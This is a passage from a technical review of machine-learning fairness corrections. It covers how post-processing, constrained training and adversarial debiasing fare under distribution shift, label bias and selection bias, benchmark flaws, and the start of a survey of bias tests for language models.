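If both groups' scores fell by 0.3, both true positive rates would fall to 58%. The model would miss more people, but equal opportunity would survive. In general,

new gap = old gap + (change in A's rate − change in B's rate)

A correction controls the gap between groups only in the population it was fitted on. Even an identical fall in everyone's scores can affect the groups differently. If the scores of B's positive cases had a standard deviation of 2 and B's cut-off were 0, B's true positive rate would also start at 69%. After everyone's scores fell by 0.3, it would be 64%, against 58% for A.

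### What each technique leaves fixed

In post-processing, the developer chooses the thresholds, and any probabilities for random decisions, to fit each group's distribution of scores in the original population. These values stay fixed when the distributions change.

Training with a fairness constraint fixes the multipliers, the weights that the reduction puts on violations. In the earlier Adult example, they gave women a cut-off of 0.425 and men one of 0.5375, because women's rate of positive decisions had been too low during training. If women's incomes later caught up, the model would still favour them by the same amount. In a group-blind model, training also fixes the estimated probability that someone with given features belongs to each group. If 90% of the people with some set of features were women in the training data, the model applies nearly the full adjustment for women to anyone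 with those features, even at a site where half of them are men.

After adversarial debiasing, a model keeps using the representation or score that hid group membership in the training data, even if the population changes. On Zhang and colleagues' artificial dataset, the debiased model subtracted a fixed amount from one group's scores to cancel the average difference between the groups' measurements. If that difference halved at a new site, the model would still subtract the full amount, and the group that had the higher scores before debiasing would now have the lower ones. An adversary's failure to predict the group on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that group membership will stay hidden at a site where the groups differ in other ways.

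### Across states and years

Ding and colleagues tested whether a fairness correction transfers between states, using the income task from their American Community Survey data. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 80% of one state's records for 2018 and adjusted the decision thresholds to achieve demographic parity by race. They then measured the corrected model on the rest of that state's records and on test data from the 49 other states. Parity in the training state did not reliably hold elsewhere. Both the parity gap and accuracy varied substantially between states, and either could rise or fall. Results were similarly unpredictable when they repeated the experiment for equal opportunity, and for demographic parity on their four other tasks.

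The passage of time had much less effect. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant, both for the uncorrected model and for models corrected before, during or after training.

National results can stay stable while those in individual states change. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) used the same census source to train income classifiers on single states in 2014 and reuse them in 2018 (this is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who looked for levelling down in tabular data). They present the results as an example of how such a shift can widen the demographic parity gap and lower accuracy. The period contained no recession, so it was a mild test. These results give a developer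 some reassurance about reusing a national model for a few ordinary years, but very little about moving a model from one state to another.

### From American clinics to Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues studied a model that names skin conditions from photographs, age and sex. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 clinical sites in two US states. The test sets were 1,924 further cases from the same service, 1,843 from Colombia, and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the right condition was among the model's top three guesses, averaged over ten training runs:

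| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap | 1.1 points | 12.9 points | 21.3 points |

The model needed no correction for age in its original population, so a developer who tested it only there would have had good reason to call it fair.

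To find out what had shifted, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then tested each variable in turn. To test the labels, they reweighted the patients so that both sites had the same mix of ages and sexes. Three of the 27 categories of condition still differed in frequency. The Colombian patients were also older, and the photographs differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one condition in older women, a typical case had five photographs instead of three. So none of the requirements for transfer were met.

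Adding the Australian and New Zealand cases made the training data more varied and roughly doubled its size, but the largest age gap in Colombia barely changed. Counting only the model's first guess, the gap was 11.5 points before and 11.4 after.

### A correction that made things worse next door

The skin model results show whether fairness transfers, but not whether a correction does. To test a correction, Schrouff and colleagues used intensive care records from one Boston hospital. Their model used data from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. They trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then tested transfer on 10,442 patients in the cardiac units.

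Before correction, accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points between age groups in both the general and the cardiac units. But accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was comparatively low in the general units and comparatively high in the cardiac ones.

Post-processing for equalized odds across age groups removed almost all of the equalized odds gap in the general units, where it was fitted, and cut the difference in accuracy to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same correction raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the difference in accuracy from 7 to 11.4 points, probably because it compensated age groups for a disadvantage they had only in the general units. Post-processing for demographic parity had little effect in the cardiac units, where the gap rose from 0.066 to 0.078, well within the variation between runs.

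Schrouff and colleagues report a remaining gap of 0.00001 in the home result. This is far below the sampling error of a test set of about 1,800 patients, so it was probably measured on the patients used to fit the correction. The deterioration in the cardiac units doesn't depend on that figure, because it compares the same patients before and after the correction. It is the clearest evidence here that a correction can do harm after a shift, rather than just stop helping, although it comes from one task in one hospital.

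### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

In a larger study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model that is fairest where it was trained is also the fairest elsewhere. (A different Yang and colleagues derived the group-blind post-processing rule.) They trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four protected attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

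They measured the error most likely to leave a sick patient untreated. For declaring an X-ray clear, that is a false positive. For detecting a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, it is a false negative.

When tested on data from the same source as their training data, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points in false negative rates between the youngest and oldest adults. Adversarial training and a method that focuses on the worst-served group could close this gap while keeping overall performance similar.

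At new sites, the ranking of models by overall performance stayed about the same, but the ranking by fairness often changed. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap at the original site and the gap at new sites was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with sex and race combined as the attribute, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps at the original site tended to have larger ones at new sites. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation, three had a positive one below 0.5, and eight had one of 0.5 or higher. A small gap at the original site is therefore some evidence of a small gap at a new one, but too weak for a hospital to rely on.

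One of their examples follows the same arithmetic as the measurement example. A model trained in California to recognise clear X-rays had almost the same false positive rate for women and men. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their overall specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on data from outside the original site. If such a loss falls mostly on one group, a gap between groups will open regardless of how the developer corrected the model on the original data.

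### Does hiding the group help?

Yang and colleagues also studied how a developer should choose a model using only data from the original site. They excluded models with poor overall performance and compared ways of choosing among the rest across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. Choosing models whose internal representation contained the least information about the group led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. The best training method used an adversary that took this representation as input.

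This is encouraging for adversarial debiasing, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. One p-value is 10⁻⁹⁴, which is too small to come from 42 settings alone. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 resamples of the same settings, and resampling does not add evidence. Many of the settings also share the same images, so they are not independent.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a reason why hiding the group might help only after a shift. Suppose the new data have the same distribution as the training data. If group information helps predict the label, a representation that hides it loses something useful. If it doesn't help, a well-trained ordinary model would have ignored it. So hiding the group can remove information that ordinary training would have kept, without hurting prediction, only if the link between group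 and label is different in the new data. The argument assumes unlimited training data and concerns accuracy, so it doesn't count against hiding the group to achieve demographic parity for its own sake.

They then trained models on medical images with three kinds of artificial bias and tested the models on data without that bias, using 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When a classifier could easily identify the group from the image, hiding the group raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group without hurting the other. When the group was hard to identify, hiding it made results substantially worse for both groups.

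Chest X-rays are a favourable case for adversarial training because classifiers can easily identify a patient's sex from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers scored 0.986 on the Boston X-rays and 0.642 on photographs of the retina from another dataset. The success of adversarial training in Yang and colleagues' study may therefore not extend to images or tables that contain less information about the group.

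### Bounds on the damage

A developer who cannot predict a shift may still be able to limit its size. Chen and colleagues derived a bound for any given model, which for two groups has this form:

new gap ≤ old gap + L_A × B_A + L_B × B_B

B_A is the largest shift the developer considers possible in group A, and L_A is the most the gap can grow per unit of that shift. In the base-rate example, the shift can be measured in points of base rate, so L is TPR − FPR, which is 0.6 for A and 0.467 for B. If each base rate can move by at most 10 points, the gap can grow by at most 6.0 + 4.7 = 10.7 points. The gap grew by the full 10.7 points because the base rates moved in opposite directions.

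If both base rates had risen by 10 points, the gap would have been only 1.3 points, but the bound would have been the same. The bound therefore shows how large the gap could get without predicting its actual size, and it is only as good as the developer's guess at B. It is useful for deciding whether to deploy at all. Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with census data and found them usable even when their assumptions held only approximately.

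### Constraints that cover many populations

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) account for population changes by reweighting the training examples to imitate other populations. They look for a classifier that meets the fairness constraint under every reweighting in a chosen set. For instance, to imitate a fall in group B's base rate from 40% to 30%, they would weight each positive example in B by 0.75 and each negative one by 1.17.

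On standard fairness datasets, their classifier kept its fairness and accuracy under many reweightings of the test data, but making it more robust reduced its accuracy. The base-rate example may explain why. Suppose the two groups' base rates can each vary independently over a range of 20 points, and the demographic parity gap must not exceed 2 points in either direction. Across that range, the gap varies by 20 points times the sum of the two groups' values of TPR − FPR. The gap can stay between −2 and +2 points only if that sum is at most 0.2, and in the example it was about 1.07. A classifier that met the requirement would be close to useless, so a developer has to choose a narrower set of populations or a looser limit.

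Reweighting also cannot add people who are missing from the sample. For example, reweighting American photographs cannot reproduce images from a camera used only in Colombia. The test populations were made by reweighting, so the experiments tested the kind of shift the method is designed to handle.

### Choosing features by their causes

Another approach is to leave out the features whose behaviour is likely to change. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives a procedure that starts from a causal diagram of the problem, including what differs between the old and new populations:

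1. Train on every possible subset of features and rank the subsets by error on the old data.
2. Starting with the most accurate subset, check in the diagram whether accuracy and fairness should both carry over.
3. Train a model with an ordinary fairness method on the first subset that passes.

If no subset passes, the procedure returns no model. The number of subsets to search also doubles with each added feature, so 30 features give more than a billion, though the developer can first discard features that predict little.

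The check is still needed when a model uses only direct causes of the label. Their link with the label should be stable, but *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) warns that keeping only these features may harm fairness under a shift. Even if income determines repayment in the same way everywhere, a recession that cuts one group's income more than another's can make the groups' selection rates and error rates diverge.

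Schrouff and colleagues found the approach hard to use in practice. It does not work when the shift affects the labels directly, as it did for the skin conditions. In the intensive care data, the method's requirements left no usable features. The method also suits named features such as income or blood pressure better than pixels. Jones and Glocker argue that every correction relies on assumptions about the causes of a gap, even if they are unstated. Developers must state these assumptions to use the method, which may be its main value.

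### Refitting on local data

The most direct remedy is to refit the correction at the new site. Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting data early from the places where a model will run, updating the model for each site where necessary, and monitoring fairness after deployment. Thresholds are the easiest part to update, and a developer can add them to a constrained or adversarially trained model instead of retraining it.

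Ding and colleagues compared national and local fitting on the income task. The gap is the rate of positive predictions for white people minus the rate for black people:

| | One national model | A separate model for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 81.7% accurate, gap of 17.7 points | 82.8% accurate, gap of 16.9 points |
| With post-processing for demographic parity | 79.2% accurate, gap of 0.3 points | 80.2% accurate, gap of −0.6 points |

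Local fitting was about one point more accurate with or without the correction, so the gain came from the models, and the correction reduced accuracy by about the same amount whether or not they were fitted locally. These are national totals, however, and gaps in opposite directions in different states can cancel out to a national gap near zero. Local fitting guards against that.

The number of local records a site needs depends on the fairness definition. Demographic parity requires only the scores and group memberships of local people, not their labels. To set a threshold that selects 22% of a group, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the developer needs about 430 people from that group.

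Equal opportunity requires people whose true label is positive, about 530 in each group for a true positive rate of 69% and the same standard error. To find that many, the developer has to label around 1,800 people in a group with a base rate of 30%, and around 5,300 if the base rate is 10%. Equalized odds also requires truly negative people, but a sample large enough for equal opportunity will usually include enough of them. Detecting a problem takes fewer labels, though still more than a small clinic may have. The 11-point gap from the measurement example would have a standard error of nearly 7 points with 100 truly positive people in each group, and 3.4 points with 400.

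Labels can also arrive late. A lender may wait two years to learn who defaulted, and it is natural to look for a shortcut in the meantime. If only base rates have changed, the selection rate reveals the new one:

base rate = (selection rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For group A in the first example, (0.28 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 gives the correct base rate of 30%. But the formula fails if the measurements have changed rather than the base rate. Suppose group B in the second example has a base rate of 30%, and its truly negative members score around −1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the new site records everyone in B 0.3 lower, the selection rate drops from 25% to 20%, and the formula gives a base rate of 21%. The developer would conclude that B had fewer qualified people and that equal opportunity still held, when the model was missing more of the qualified ones. A few hundred labelled positives from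 group B would expose the mistake.

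## Why the best method differs from one dataset to another

Local labels can reveal a failed correction only if the labels are correct. Label bias means that labels are wrong in ways that depend on the group, for example because assessors scored women too low. Selection bias means that the sample represents some groups poorly. Each fairness method is suited to only some of these biases, so a method that works best on one dataset can do harm on another, even if the model stays at the same site.

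### One set of records, three explanations

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, which rate 500 of the men and 300 of the women as qualified. A model trained on them satisfies equalized odds. In both groups it selects 80% of the people recorded as qualified and 10% of the rest, which comes to 45% of the men and 31% of the women. Three different histories could lie behind these numbers:

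- Label bias: 500 of the women were qualified, but assessors rated 200 of them as unqualified because they had taken career breaks.
- Selection bias: the ratings are correct, but the files of 400 qualified women are missing. There were really 1,400 women, half of them qualified.
- A true difference in base rates: the records are complete and correct.

The employer could leave the model alone, or reach demographic parity by also selecting some of the rejected women at random. Measured against the truth, the results are:

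| History | Equalized odds in the records | Demographic parity in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Selects 52% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men | Selects 62% of qualified women, but also 28% of unqualified women |
| Selection bias | Selects 45% of all women and 45% of all men | Selects 56% of all women and 45% of all men |
| True difference | Selects 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in both groups | Selects 84% of qualified women, but also 28% of unqualified women |

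If selection bias has left qualified women out of the data, equalized odds gives the right answer and parity overcorrects, provided the missing women resemble the other qualified women. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves more generally that a parity gap of zero in a sample with selection bias does not imply a gap of zero in the population. If men and women in the population truly differ in qualifications, equalized odds treats equally qualified people alike, and parity makes sense only if the employer wants to compensate for whatever caused the difference.

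With label bias, equalized odds preserves the bias. The model has learned to treat the 200 wrongly rated women as unqualified, so it selects only 20 of them. Compare it with a model that ignores career breaks and selects 80% of all qualified women:

| Results for women | Model that follows the records | Model that ignores career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, by the records | 80% | 80% |
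| False positive rate, by the records | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy, by the records | 87% | 73% |
| True positive rate, in truth | 52% | 80% |
| False positive rate, in truth | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy, in truth | 71% | 85% |

The second model treats women exactly as the employer's model treats men. Measured against the records, however, it violates equalized odds by 20 percentage points and is 14 points less accurate, so a developer who trusted the records would reject it. Both models satisfy equal opportunity, because the true positive rate calculated from the records excludes the wrongly rated women.

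Random label errors also cause problems if they are more common in one group than the other. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, and random errors affect 40% of one group's labels and 20% of the other's. A model that got every true label right would have a recorded true positive rate of 60% in the first group and 80% in the second, so enforcing equalized odds would make the model worse. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) confirmed this in a simulation, where models trained for equalized odds agreed less with the best possible classifier about the minority group as the gap between the groups' error rates grew.

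The employer's records are identical in all three histories, so no one can tell from the records alone which correction is right. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem.

### Adding bias on purpose

Researchers can test these predictions by taking data they consider fair and corrupting it in a known way. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) used records of 649 school students and of about 7,000 students on each of two Open University courses. Pass rates for men and women differed by less than 6 percentage points, and the researchers treated the original results as correct.

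To add label bias, the researchers subtracted a penalty from one sex's grades, added random noise and reapplied the pass mark. To add selection bias, they removed students in one of three ways: at random from one group, mostly from that group's low scorers, or from students who passed in one group and students who failed in the other. They then trained models on the altered data, with and without eight corrections that act before or after training, and tested them on both the altered and the original data.

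On one of the Open University courses, the ranking of the methods depended on the kind of bias:

- Under label bias, reject-option classification (which changes only uncertain decisions) did best when tuned for demographic parity or equal opportunity. By the damaged labels, both versions looked poor. Post-processing for equalized odds, relabelling and deleting the protected attribute looked good by the damaged labels but lost a lot of accuracy by the original ones.
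- When one group's passes and the other's fails were missing, reject-option classification for demographic parity created a bias against the favoured group, and so did relabelling. Reweighting, deleting the protected attribute and reject-option classification for equal opportunity all improved both fairness and accuracy.

The parity version of reject-option classification was among the best methods for one fault and harmful for the other, as expected from the employer example. The equal opportunity version did well in both cases, although Legast and colleagues had expected it to retain some bias. It probably did well because equal opportunity does not penalise a model for selecting people wrongly recorded as negative.

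The experiment somewhat favours demographic parity, because it defines the fair outcome as nearly equal pass rates across groups. It also leaves out methods that act during training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) provides some evidence on those. It studied models that outline parts of face photographs, trained on outlines that were systematically too small for one group. Adversarial training and a fairness penalty brought little or no improvement. With the strongest bias, the difference between groups in how well the outlines matched the true shapes stayed at about 12 points, about the same as without correction.

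Artificial bias may be simpler than real bias. In 2023, Lenders and Calders built a dataset with real mistakes by asking people to guess from descriptions of students whether they would pass. The guesses serve as biased labels and the actual results as fair ones. Legast and colleagues report that some methods that did well when measured against the guesses did worse against the actual results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used the same data to test a method in which the developer describes how the labels became biased. The method came close to the true gap between boys and girls and predicted the actual results better than the methods it was compared with, but the researchers had supplied the rate of bias in the guesses, which a developer would rarely know.

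### Why wrong labels usually do more damage than missing people

Without any correction, label bias badly hurt Legast and colleagues' models, while removing people at random had almost no effect beyond shrinking the dataset. Removing people selectively also had little effect on the two large courses until the researchers removed the most informative features as well. Selection bias distorted testing more than training, because a fair model can show a large parity gap on a test set that lacks one group's successful members.

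Ceccon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with seven datasets. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of its positive labels to negative, and left the test data unchanged. Underrepresentation mattered less than they had expected from the literature. Label bias combined with strong proxies could be far more harmful.

Proxies matter because a model can reproduce a bias against one group only if it can tell who belongs to that group. The harm from the same label errors can therefore range from almost none to serious, depending on the dataset. Jones and Glocker showed this with medical images by relabelling a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, in 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Where a classifier found the group hard to identify, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model applied what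 it had learned from the other group's correct labels. Where the group was easy to identify, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell, and it fell further the easier the group was to identify.

### Changing the balance of the training data

Datasets also differ in how common each label is and how strongly it is associated with one group. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) varied both by resampling the training data while keeping the test data fixed. They compared eight methods on three kinds of text.

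The first task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with the writer's ethnicity inferred from dialect. In the standard training data, 80% of happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of sad ones are in Standard American English. The second was to identify which of 28 occupations a biography describes. In that dataset, 91% of the nurses are women, compared with 15% of the surgeons. The third was to rate a Facebook post from 1 to 9 for how positive it is, with the writer's gender as the protected attribute.

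| Training data | Best methods | Methods that struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, as many happy as sad | Most did about equally well | INLP |
| Tweets, 90% happy | Reweighting; a penalty on loss differences across every combination of label and group | Most of the others |
| Biographies, changing only the gender mix within occupations | Adversarial training | Downsampling, which discards examples |
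| Biographies, changing the occupation mix as well | The same loss penalty | A resampling method that stopped working when some groups were almost empty |
| Facebook posts | INLP | Reweighting |

INLP repeatedly removes the direction a linear classifier uses to predict the group. It was the weakest method on balanced tweets but the best on Facebook posts, where it raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.63 to 0.70 and narrowed the gap between the correlations for men and women from 14.8 points to 11.5. Han and colleagues suspect that a simple linear method suits a small dataset because more complex methods overfit it.

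The adversaries used in adversarial training predict the group without seeing the task label, so having 28 occupations instead of two does not make the prediction harder. But Han and colleagues measured fairness by whether true positive rates were equal across groups, which a method that ignores the label cannot precisely target, and adversarial training did worse than the best methods on tweets.

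### Correcting for the wrong groups

Correcting for sex, the usual response when a model works worse for women, can fail. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with earlier work on an X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the sexes did not help. The model was using chest drains and wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in the images of one sex.

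Alloula and colleagues reproduced the problem in four datasets of images and text by building in a shortcut, such as a pacemaker that usually appears when there is fluid around the lungs. In the training data, the shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. In the test data, it was right half the time. They trained 306 models, using four methods and many ways of dividing people into groups. Averaged over the two methods that reweight the data, the results were:

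| Groups used in the correction | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Protected group | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Protected group, shortcut and label | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Correcting for the protected group was no better than doing nothing, and it lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. This is because giving one group more weight can only move the shortcut's success rate between 80% and 95%, so the model still learns to rely on it. Giving more weight to the cases where the shortcut fails can bring the rate down to 50%, which is the rate in the test data. A method that aligns the model's internal representations of the groups had the same weakness as giving one group more weight.

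Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to base the correction on those groups. The gap between them should still be measured. This advice is hard to follow outside an experiment because a developer often does not know what the shortcut is and has no labels for it. In their tests, finer groups did no harm, and the reweighting methods still beat an ordinary model when more than 10% of the labels marking the shortcut groups were wrong. Grouping people at random generally made results worse.

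### Fourteen datasets and 45,079 runs

The benchmark *FFB* made a broader comparison of methods that act during training. It covers tables of data and photographs, with a further test on online comments, and took 14,428 hours of computing on graphics processors. Before comparing any corrections, it checked whether ordinary models had a gap to correct. The table gives the demographic parity gap for some of the datasets, with the standard deviation over ten runs that used different splits and seeds:

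| Dataset and protected attribute | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| Census employment task, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Census change-of-address task, race | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

*FFB* advises against using seven of the 29 combinations of dataset and attribute because the gap between groups is too small. Any method tested on these seven will appear to achieve parity. Six of them come from three of the five tasks that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. *FFB* marks three more combinations as unstable.

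Whether a dataset is a good test of a method depends on the fairness definition. When groups are defined by sex, the employment task has almost no parity gap but scores 10.8 ± 0.2 on the benchmark's measure of equalized odds, a large and very stable violation. It would therefore be a poor test of a parity method but a reasonable test of a method that targets error rates.

HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy, doing especially well on tabular data and less well on photographs. This is the dependence penalty whose lead on Adult disappeared when Ganesh and colleagues changed the training settings. For most methods, strengthening the correction reliably narrowed the gap between groups, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

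Unlike the other methods, adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, and changing its strength had no consistent effect. The benchmark used the gradient reversal version, so these results are not direct evidence against Zhang and colleagues' update, which includes a projection term. Madras and colleagues' method also uses an adversary, but its gap stayed steadier during training than that of any other fairness method.

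Gaps generally fluctuated more than accuracy during training. *FFB* got stable results by cutting the learning rate to a tenth every 50 steps and stopping once the rate was very small. This rule helps developers avoid stopping at a moment when the gap happens to be low.

### What the usual test sets reward

The Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets each have a flaw that favours some bias-reduction methods over others. Defrance and colleagues cite researchers who judged all three datasets unsuitable for comparing these methods.

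Adult's high income cut-off leaves few high-earning women to test on. It also favors methods that approach parity by predicting a low income for nearly everyone, as some of Lohaus and colleagues' models did. A different cut-off would change the base rates, and therefore the size of the gap and the accuracy lost in closing it.

The labels in COMPAS are a problem because they record new arrests rather than new crimes. Ceccon and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Bao and colleagues, note that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against black Americans. A method that equalises error rates on COMPAS may therefore be measuring those errors against biased labels, as the employer's model did.

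German Credit has only 1,000 people, about 190 of them aged 25 or under. If a developer tests on a fifth of the data, the younger group's approval rate is calculated from around 38 people and has a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points. Such a test can detect only very large differences between methods. The small sample probably explains much of the instability in *FFB*'s results for age.

These flaws matter more because researchers keep reusing the same data. Methods selected over years for doing well on Adult will suit a large table with reliable group labels, a rare positive label and a big parity gap. Narrow comparisons add to the problem. Defrance and colleagues found that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of older ones, mostly published between 2016 and 2019.

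Scoring every method by the recorded labels also means assuming that those labels are right. In the employer example, this would rank the biased model 14 points above the fair one. Legast and colleagues looked at nine earlier comparisons and found that only two included data with both biased and fair labels, and only one used data with a known kind of bias. Cruz and Hardt, whose large study favoured post-processing, likewise took their survey labels as given. This practice may partly explain an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy. When Legast and colleagues tested on the original labels, fairness and accuracy often improved together.

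### Can a developer predict what will transfer?

*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) takes a more hopeful view. If two datasets have equivalent biases, a method that works on one should work on the other, and a developer could check this before training.

The framework measures bias as I(Ŷ; A | Y), which is how much a model's decision reveals about the attribute A once the true label is known. It is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. Mehta's theorem says that if two problems have similar values, and their features overlap enough, then accuracy for the worst-served group will also be similar. Another result converts a shortcut into an imbalance between groups. If α is the difference between how often the attribute appears with positive and with negative labels, the equivalent ratio is

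r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) × (share of positive labels)/(share of negative labels)

Suppose half the labels are positive and an attribute appears in 95% of positive examples and 5% of negative ones. Then α is 0.9 and r is 19. Among examples with the attribute, positives already outnumber negatives by 19 to 1. In a symmetrical case like this, the formula describes one dataset in two ways, so it gives no reason to think two different datasets will behave alike.

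The experiments look impressive at first. Across six pairs of problems, the predicted difference in worst-group accuracy was within half a point of the observed one. Methods moved from one problem to another lost at most 2.6 points compared with training afresh. On closer inspection, there are several difficulties:

- Mehta concludes that equivalent problems differ by less than 3 points, but three of the six pairs differ by between 3.7 and 5.8.
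- The reported difference between celebrity photographs and the Adult data is 3.7 points. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary models have worst-group accuracies of 47.2% and 71.2% on them, which is a difference of 24 points.
- The theorem requires both problems to have the same kind of features, but the pairs mix photographs with text and with census records. It is hard to see how a model trained on faces could process a census record without retraining, and the paper does not explain it.
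- Only two methods were transferred. One gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and the other retrains a network's last layer. Neither is adversarial debiasing, a constraint on the gap or a group-specific threshold.

The measure also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. The employer's model shows no bias when measured against those labels, so the framework would treat it as equivalent to a model that is actually fair.

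The idea behind the framework has better support from other work. Alloula and colleagues built the same shortcut into handwritten digits, X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments, and broadly the same groupings helped or hurt in all four. Legast and colleagues' conclusions about testing on biased data also held across their datasets. A correction may well transfer to another dataset when the gap has the same cause. But a developer has to identify that cause, which the researchers already knew because they had created it.

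### Recording where a method was tested

With better documentation, a developer could at least see how different a new dataset is from the ones a method has succeeded on. Defrance and colleagues propose BiMi Sheets, short forms that each describe one implementation of a bias mitigation method. A sheet has six parts: basic details such as authors and version, what the method does, where it acts and with which models, which fairness definition it targets, what software it needs, and which datasets it has been tested on. They have published 24 sheets in a searchable online collection.

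Their survey of existing toolkits suggests the need is real. For 11 of the 13 methods they checked in AIF360, the documentation did not make clear which kinds of protected attribute the method could handle, such as whether it worked for more than two groups. Developers needed expert knowledge to work out many other properties.

The list of tested datasets is the most useful part of a method's sheet for judging whether the method will transfer to other data, but you can tell little about what is wrong with a dataset from its name. None of the sheet's fixed labels covers the kind of bias a method assumes, though the free text could include it. For example, the sheet for a demographic parity method could note that the method suits label bias and may overcorrect under selection bias.

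Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, which describes a dataset by measures of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies. In a case study on popular datasets, the profile helped to predict the risk of discrimination and whether a correction would be useful. They present it as a first version, and its measure of label bias needs the most caution. That measure uses no outside information, but the employer's records would look the same whether the labels were wrong, women were missing from the data or the difference was real. To tell these apart, the employer would have to check for missing files and ask independent assessors to rate a sample of the women again.

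## The same techniques in language models

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and people then use the same model to screen job applications, translate letters or answer questions. All three kinds of correction exist for language models, but it is harder to define what they should correct. The employer with 2,000 personnel records had a decision, a sex and a label for each person, even if some labels were wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story about a surgeon supplies none of these, and no single story is correct.

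Researchers therefore build test sets of sentences or prompts. They usually change only the group mentioned, or set a stereotyped answer against another one, and count how the output differs. These are the main tests:

| Test | Material | What it counts | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Stored word vectors | How much closer male words are than female words to, say, career words rather than family words | 0 |
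| SEAT | The same, with words placed in short sentences | The same | 0 |
| StereoSet | A sentence with a gap and several endings | How often the model gives the stereotyped ending a higher probability than its opposite | 50% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Two sentences that differ in a few words | How often the stereotyped sentence is more probable | 50% |
| WinoBias | A sentence with two occupations and a pronoun | How far the choice of occupation depends on "he" or "she" | No difference |
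| WinoMT | Similar sentences to translate | Gaps in accuracy between men and women, and between stereotyped and reversed roles | 0 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | A question that the text does not answer | How often the model answers "not enough info" | 100% |
| Word association test | A list of words and two names | How far the model pairs words with names by stereotype | 0 |
| Paired résumés | One résumé under different names | The difference in interview rates | 0 |

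A useless model can get a perfect score on some of these tests. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, point out that a model choosing endings at random would score a perfect 50% on StereoSet. StereoSet therefore also measures how often a model ranks a sensible ending above a nonsensical one, such as "our housekeeper is computer".

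Some of the tests resemble the fairness definitions used for tabular data. The résumé test measures demographic parity among people with identical qualifications. In half of the 3,160 WinoBias sentences, the wording makes clear which occupation the pronoun refers to, which gives researchers a true label for comparing accuracy between groups. The other half are ambiguous, so researchers can compare only how often the model picks each occupation.

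### Where the corrections act

Methods such as INLP, LEACE, adversarial training and SentenceDebias remove group information from the model's internal representations. SentenceDebias, for example, estimates the directions along which sentence representations change when "he" becomes "she", and subtracts them.

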